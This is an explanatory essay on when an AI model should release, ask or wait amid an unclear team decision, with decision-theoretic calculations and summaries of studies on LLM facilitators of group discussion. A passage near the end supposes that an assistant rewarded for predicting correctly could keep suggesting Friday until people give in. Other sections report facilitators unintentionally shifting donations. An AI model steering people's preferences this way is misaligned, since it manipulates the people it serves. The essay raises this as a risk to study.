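An assistant that isn't sure what the Friday team has decided can release the new version anyway, ask somebody, or wait. It can also join the discussion and help the team decide, which gives it more influence over the outcome. The choice between acting and asking is the easiest to analyse, because it takes only a short calculation once somebody has assigned values to the consequences.

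### Acting or asking, in numbers

Suppose a release is worth 1 if the team has settled on Friday and costs 10 if it hasn't. Asking costs 0.2 in interruptions and delay, and doing nothing is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the team has settled on Friday, and people always answer correctly, then

value of acting = p − 10(1 − p)

value of asking = p − 0.2

An assistant that asks never incurs the loss of 10, because it releases the software only after getting a yes. The table shows the formulas' results for the two sets of odds from the earlier calculation about Ana and Ben's ten statements.

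| How the assistant counts the statements | Odds that the team has settled | Acting | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent signals | 1024 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Two independent signals | 4 to 1 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

Overcounting Ana's voice therefore reverses the choice. The assistant would release the software expecting a gain of about 0.99, when a realistic estimate would be a loss of 1.2.

Acting is better only if 10(1 − p) is less than 0.2, so the assistant has to be more than 98% confident. In general, the threshold is

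1 − (cost of asking) / (cost of a mistake)

The benefit of a correct release doesn't affect the choice between acting and asking, because the assistant gets it either way. If nobody were available to answer, the assistant would have to choose between acting and doing nothing, and should still act only if the release were more than about 91% likely to be correct.

These numbers are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If the team could undo a release within minutes, so that a wrong one counted as a loss of only 1, the threshold would fall to 80%. At 4 to 1, acting and asking would tie at 0.6. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that simulates the benefit of acting immediately and of asking a question first, taking into account whether the user can correct its action. It completed more tasks successfully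 than the alternatives it was compared with, and asked fewer questions.

*Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general formula, for an assistant with several possible questions:

net value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − cost of asking

The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, or stops asking if no question has a positive net value. At 4 to 1, the best action without asking is to do nothing, so the question's net value is 0.8 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.6. At 1024 to 1, the assistant is already almost certain, and the same question has a net value of about −0.19.

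People may decide whether to ask a question in a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models human clarification questions using expected regret, which is how much someone can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full knowledge. For a release at 4 to 1, expected regret is a fifth of 10, or 2, ten times the loss from asking.

### What a question costs a team

How much a question burdens people depends on who has to answer it and what else they are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats a person's attention as shared among several tasks. An agent that looks for missing information itself leaves people free to help with other tasks. If it does ask, it can keep working while it waits for an answer. Ana's assistant could reread the transcript, check whether the tests can finish by Friday, and draft the customer notes without releasing anything. But even drafting the notes could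 favor one side if Dev sees them and concludes that the date is fixed.

Badly judged interruptions can also make people trust an agent less. In a study of 30 students and professionals, *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) found that when the work was equally good, participants chose the agent that matched the user's preferred level of intervention in 88.3% of comparisons. Trust declined when an agent repeatedly misjudged that level. A team that gets too many questions might also start answering them carelessly, making the answers less useful.

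The assistant can also wait. If the meeting was on Tuesday, waiting until Wednesday does very little harm and may show whether people start planning around Friday. Waiting becomes a serious problem only when somebody needs to start work that depends on the answer.

### When people give the wrong answer

So far the calculation has assumed that people answer correctly. But a team that hasn't settled on anything might still say yes, because everyone is busy and Ana is reading the channel. Suppose a settled team always says yes and an unsettled team says yes with probability *f*. At 4 to 1, if the assistant releases after a yes, asking is worth

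0.8 − 10 × 0.2 × f − 0.2

| How often an unsettled team says yes | Probability that the team has settled, after a yes | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0.6 |
| 10% of the time | 98% | 0.4 |
| 20% of the time | 95% | 0.2 |
| 30% of the time | 93% | 0.0 |
| 50% of the time | 89% | −0.2 |

In the last row, 89% is below the 91% needed to justify a release, so the assistant shouldn't act even after a yes. Asking therefore can't change what it does and only wastes people's time. Mistaken noes do less damage than mistaken yeses, since they only delay a release that the team wanted.

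Asking the same people again wouldn't help much. If Chloe said yes the first time to avoid an argument, she'll probably say yes again for the same reason.

A more burdensome way of asking can be worthwhile if it gets more honest answers. Suppose a question in the team channel has a burden of 0.2 and gets a false yes half of the time, while a private poll has a burden of 0.4 and gets a false yes only 10% of the time. The public question has a net value of −0.2, and the poll has a net value of 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2.

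### Four ways to ask

| What the assistant could ask | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "I have the full version going out on Friday. Is that what you decided?" | People who left with different versions of the plan | A yes may mean only that nobody wants another meeting |
| "Can anyone not live with Friday?" | Serious objections | Someone who won't object to Ana may not do so in front of her now |
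| "Can you accept Friday?", sent privately to each member | Doubts that people kept from the group | People may not trust the assistant with the answer |
| "Who sets the release date?" | Whose agreement the release needs | Members may disagree, or may never have thought about it |

Reading the decision back works best for checking details. If Ed thinks the team agreed to ship the reduced version, he can easily say so, because he would be correcting a note rather than challenging his boss. Reading back works less well for finding out whether people accept the plan. For that, the assistant should at least require an explicit reply from each person instead of treating silence as a yes.

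Resnick's IETF method of inviting objections makes disagreement a normal answer. A private poll is the only one of the four options that would probably reveal what Dev thinks, but the team may still not take his view into account. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* reports that in the South Korean experiment where an AI relayed a junior member's views, groups' final decisions matched the senior members' preferences in 80% of cases across all conditions.

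The assistant should usually ask about authority first. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no informational value if the answer wouldn't change what the agent believes, what it has permission to do, or how good its options are. Asking Ana whether she wants to ship on Friday is therefore useless, because everybody knows she does. Asking who sets the date is useful because the answer could change what the assistant is allowed to do. If Ana sets it, she can authorise the release herself, and the assistant doesn't need to work out what Chloe meant by "fine" before acting. If the members give different answers, the assistant knows not to release anything yet.

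Small changes in wording can affect the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that changed the wording of questions asking people to compare routes through a simple grid world. When the researchers added squares with unpredictable effects, the new wording significantly shifted people's preferences, but towards a pattern the researchers hadn't intended. An assistant that asks only about Friday could similarly make Friday seem like the default, so it would be fairer to list the reduced version and the delay as well.

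### Facilitators that help people share what they know

If the team hasn't decided, asking what it decided won't help the assistant much. The assistant could instead act as a facilitator, managing the discussion without making the decision. Several recent experiments have tested this approach with real people.

The most encouraging result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, November 2026). In a text chat, 138 groups of three strangers chose one of three candidates for a faculty job. It was a hidden-profile task in which each person's information favoured a different candidate. The researchers randomly gave each group no facilitator, a shared one, or a private one for each member.

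The facilitator wasn't told which candidate was best. After each new message, GPT-5 scored how helpful each of three interventions would be, from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, and arguing against an emerging consensus. If the top score was above 70, the facilitator wrote the highest-scoring kind of message, but held it back if somebody had posted in the meantime.

With either kind of facilitator, 56.5% of groups voted unanimously for the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without one. Facilitated groups also sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement, after adjusting for how much they talked.

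Part of this improvement is that more groups agreed, since the researchers counted a group as successful only if all three members chose the right candidate. They also report odds ratios for how much facilitation raised the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate, and these imply the last two rows of this table.

| Result, out of 46 groups in each condition | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
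|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Divided | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Among the groups that agreed, 65% chose the right candidate without a facilitator and 69% with one. The facilitators produced many more agreements, but only slightly more reliable ones. They were still useful, because most of the additional agreements were on the right candidate. But an assistant that sees a unanimous vote after helping a group shouldn't be much more confident in the choice than if the group had agreed without help.

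An exploratory analysis raises a similar doubt. In some groups, at most one member had facts by the end that pointed clearly to the right candidate. Those groups still agreed on that candidate 45% of the time with a facilitator, compared with 21% without one. There were few such groups, but some of the correct votes may have come from people going along with a colleague. They had a reason to, since everyone got a bonus only if the vote was unanimous and correct.

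The facilitators didn't noticeably change how evenly people talked. The Gini coefficient of words per person, which is 0 when everyone says the same amount, averaged about 0.19 and was similar in all three conditions. It would be about 0.47 for the Friday meeting, so the experiment shows little about what a facilitator could do in a group with someone like Ana.

Participants rated the shared facilitator higher than the private ones on nearly every question, and some disliked that members got different messages. This is a problem if the assistant needs to ask Dev something privately. It could reduce suspicion by telling the whole team that it is sending everyone the same question.

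### More facts without better decisions

An earlier and larger experiment found no improvement in decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. They randomly assigned each group to have no help, a single message encouraging members to share information, a human facilitator without professional training, or GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds.

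| Result | No help | One message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups with no help. But the differences in the second row could be due to chance. Sharing facts wasn't the only difficulty. If the groups with GPT-4o had simply added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% of them would have chosen the best city, but only 23% chose it.

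A difference between the two tasks could explain much of the conflict. In the city task, everyone's information initially favoured the same wrong option. In the job-candidate task, people were split three ways, so the groups began with a disagreement they had to discuss. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that a shared bias would make their task harder. The facilitators also differed, since GPT-4o posted on a schedule and didn't argue against an early consensus. Neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered.

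Alsobay and colleagues also found that GPT-4o addressed somebody by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some participants said this helped them join in, while others felt pressured or singled out. Dev might well answer if the assistant asked him in front of Ana, but he might not say what he thinks.

### Facilitators when there is no right answer

The closest experiment to the Friday meeting may be one about dividing charitable donations, because that decision, like choosing a release date, has no correct answer to check against. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 of real donations. Each group had three five-minute discussions, each about three charities. One study compared three AI models as facilitators. The other compared a facilitator that summarised,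 one that watched for problems such as premature consensus, and no facilitator.

The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, possibly because the median score after the first discussion was already about 91 out of 100. People still preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive. But in the second study, people's message counts were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and people wrote slightly fewer messages. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

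The facilitators also changed where some of the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarising one, though nobody had told the facilitators to disfavour it. Based on the transcripts, the researchers think that restating one person's unusual proposal made it look more legitimate and gave the others a number to start from. This explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain because they hadn't planned the analysis. An assistant that keeps summarising Ana's case for Friday could sway the group towards Friday in the same way, without recommending it.

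### Knowing when to stay quiet

Some researchers have tried to build facilitators that intervene less. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a facilitator that follows 53 written rules. A language model developed the rules from records of 432 facilitated conversations, including transcripts, results and participants' feedback. It revised them over several rounds, keeping rules that another model judged helpful.

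Under these rules, the facilitator stays quiet while people are replying quickly to each other. It invites quieter members to speak, asks one person one question at a time, and avoids suggesting numbers that could anchor the group. The researchers tested the facilitator in 462 live conversations, in which groups of three discussed policy, negotiated over money or chose a charity.

The facilitator took 24.7% fewer turns than facilitators that followed instructions written by people, and participants rated friction lower, at 1.42 compared with 1.60 on a five-point scale. Unanimous agreement on a charity was also lower, at 83.8% compared with 88.2%, but that difference could easily be chance. The two sets of conversations came from separate studies with different people, so the facilitator may not have caused all of these differences.

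The facilitator's rules against rechecking agreements could be risky for the Friday team. They make the facilitator pleasant to work with, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes accepts a quick consensus it should have questioned. It could mistake Ana's "so we're agreed" for a real agreement and leave Chloe's condition untested.

Other systems separate the decision to speak from the choice of words. *GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to read each new message and choose one of six actions: staying silent, giving emotional support, making a suggestion, correcting a fact, adding background or adjusting the tone. A larger model then writes a reply unless the choice is to stay silent. The researchers trained and tested the small model on 2,500 labelled excerpts from group chats. The six actions don't include asking what the group has decided,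 so software that followed this list would need another action before it could confirm an intention.

### Agents that prompt people to reconsider

An assistant can also slow a group down when its members believe contradictory things. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (Nath, Graff and colleagues, 2025) defines a "frictive state" as one in which one person believes a claim relevant to the task and another sees evidence against it. The state matters if it blocks progress or puts the task at serious risk. A "friction intervention" prompts people to re-examine the evidence, and the assistant can make one without saying who is right.

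If Ben thinks the tests cover Chloe's bug and Chloe thinks they don't, the assistant could ask which test covers it. That would be more useful than asking whether everyone is happy with Friday, because it gives the team something to check.

People make such interventions rarely, so the researchers had GPT-4o generate most of the training examples. Each one has a conversation, a description of the conflicting beliefs, a better intervention and a worse one. Training then minimises the average of

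(1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′))²

ΔR measures how much more the new model favours the better intervention over the worse one than the original model did, given the conversation and the description of the conflict. ΔR′ measures the same thing given only the conversation, and including it encourages the model to respond well even without the description. β determines how strong the preference should become, since the expression is smallest when ΔR + ΔR′ equals 1/β.

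On a card puzzle, GPT-4o, used as the judge, picked this model's interventions over those of a basic fine-tuned model 75.7% of the time. A model trained with DPO, a standard method, won the same comparison 70.8% of the time. GPT-4o had also generated the training data, so its judgement isn't fully independent. Nobody in the experiment received an intervention.

A follow-up paper, *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025), tested the interventions on simulated groups. In one version of the card puzzle, group members had instructions to acknowledge the interventions but not act on them. Groups with the friction agent solved the puzzle 52.6% of the time, compared with 42.8% for groups with the DPO agent, although the DPO groups agreed on slightly more claims. In a standard version of the task with coloured blocks, the DPO groups again agreed on more claims, but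 16.6% of their claims were wrong, compared with 7.1% for the friction agent's groups. An assistant trained to maximise agreement could therefore make a group worse at its task.

Oddly, the friction agent's groups did better on the card puzzle when they were instructed to ignore the agent, which makes it harder to know how its interventions helped. Simulated groups also agree too easily, as Shao found, so these results justify testing friction agents with people but not deploying them.

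Friction agents would help with only some of the Friday team's disagreement. Ana and Chloe may accept all the same facts and still want different dates. And if Chloe never mentions the bug, the conversation contains no contradiction to detect. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a newer project that infers what speakers believe about each other's beliefs, warns that wrong inferences could lead to unnecessary interventions. It also warns that software could use the same method to exploit people's differences in belief instead of resolving them.

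### Changing the intention by trying to read it

All of these methods can change what they are meant to measure. Suppose the Friday team intends nothing in particular, and the assistant asks whether to release the new version. If all five people reply yes, they may have formed a joint commitment by answering. The assistant can now act on that commitment, but it can't conclude that it existed when the meeting ended.

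Even helping people think before a discussion can change the result. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an AI guided people through their own views on policy questions before they met as a group. Their agreement ratings changed in 30.1% of cases, compared with 17.4% in the control condition. In the discussions that followed, the gap between a group's most extreme opinions narrowed by 0.56 points, compared with 0.37 in the control condition. The researchers point out that the initial shifts could have come from careful reflection or from steering by the AI.

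The problem gets worse if developers reward an assistant for finding agreement or predicting correctly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) offers a working definition, which is roughly that an AI has an incentive to push someone towards certain preferences if the person would most likely end up with them when the AI does whatever scores best, but not when it does nothing. If Ana's team would drift towards a delay without the assistant, an assistant that had predicted the team would settle on Friday could improve its score by repeatedly suggesting Friday until people gave in.

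People can also express more agreement without endorsing a plan more. In the hiring experiment, the extra messages of agreement came from people whose bonus depended on a unanimous vote. In a real team, people might agree because the assistant has asked three times and they want to get back to work. The assistant would see more yeses and become more confident, although nobody liked the plan any more than before.

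The best reply is that agreement based on better information is a gain, whoever prompted it. Teams always form intentions under some influence. Ana's confident summary probably affected her colleagues more than a neutral question would have, so keeping the assistant silent wouldn't reveal an intention free of influence. If a question from the assistant leads Chloe to mention the bug, and the team then chooses to delay, Ana might well be glad the assistant asked.

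Some evidence supports this reply. In the hiring experiment, groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 for groups without one. Tessler and colleagues report that people who used the Habermas Machine often said they had learned about the issue and about other views, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. This second finding is weaker than it looks, because people may not notice when they are being influenced. In the charity experiment, participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted the money.

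I think the reply works when the members can say what changed their minds. Ana can check a reason like "Chloe told us about the bug," and the others can weigh it, which they can't do with "The assistant kept bringing it up." The next day, when nobody is waiting for their answers to end a meeting, the assistant could also ask each member privately whether they still accept the decision. If all five do, its notes should say that the team decided to delay after the assistant asked about objections, not that the team had intended to delay all along.
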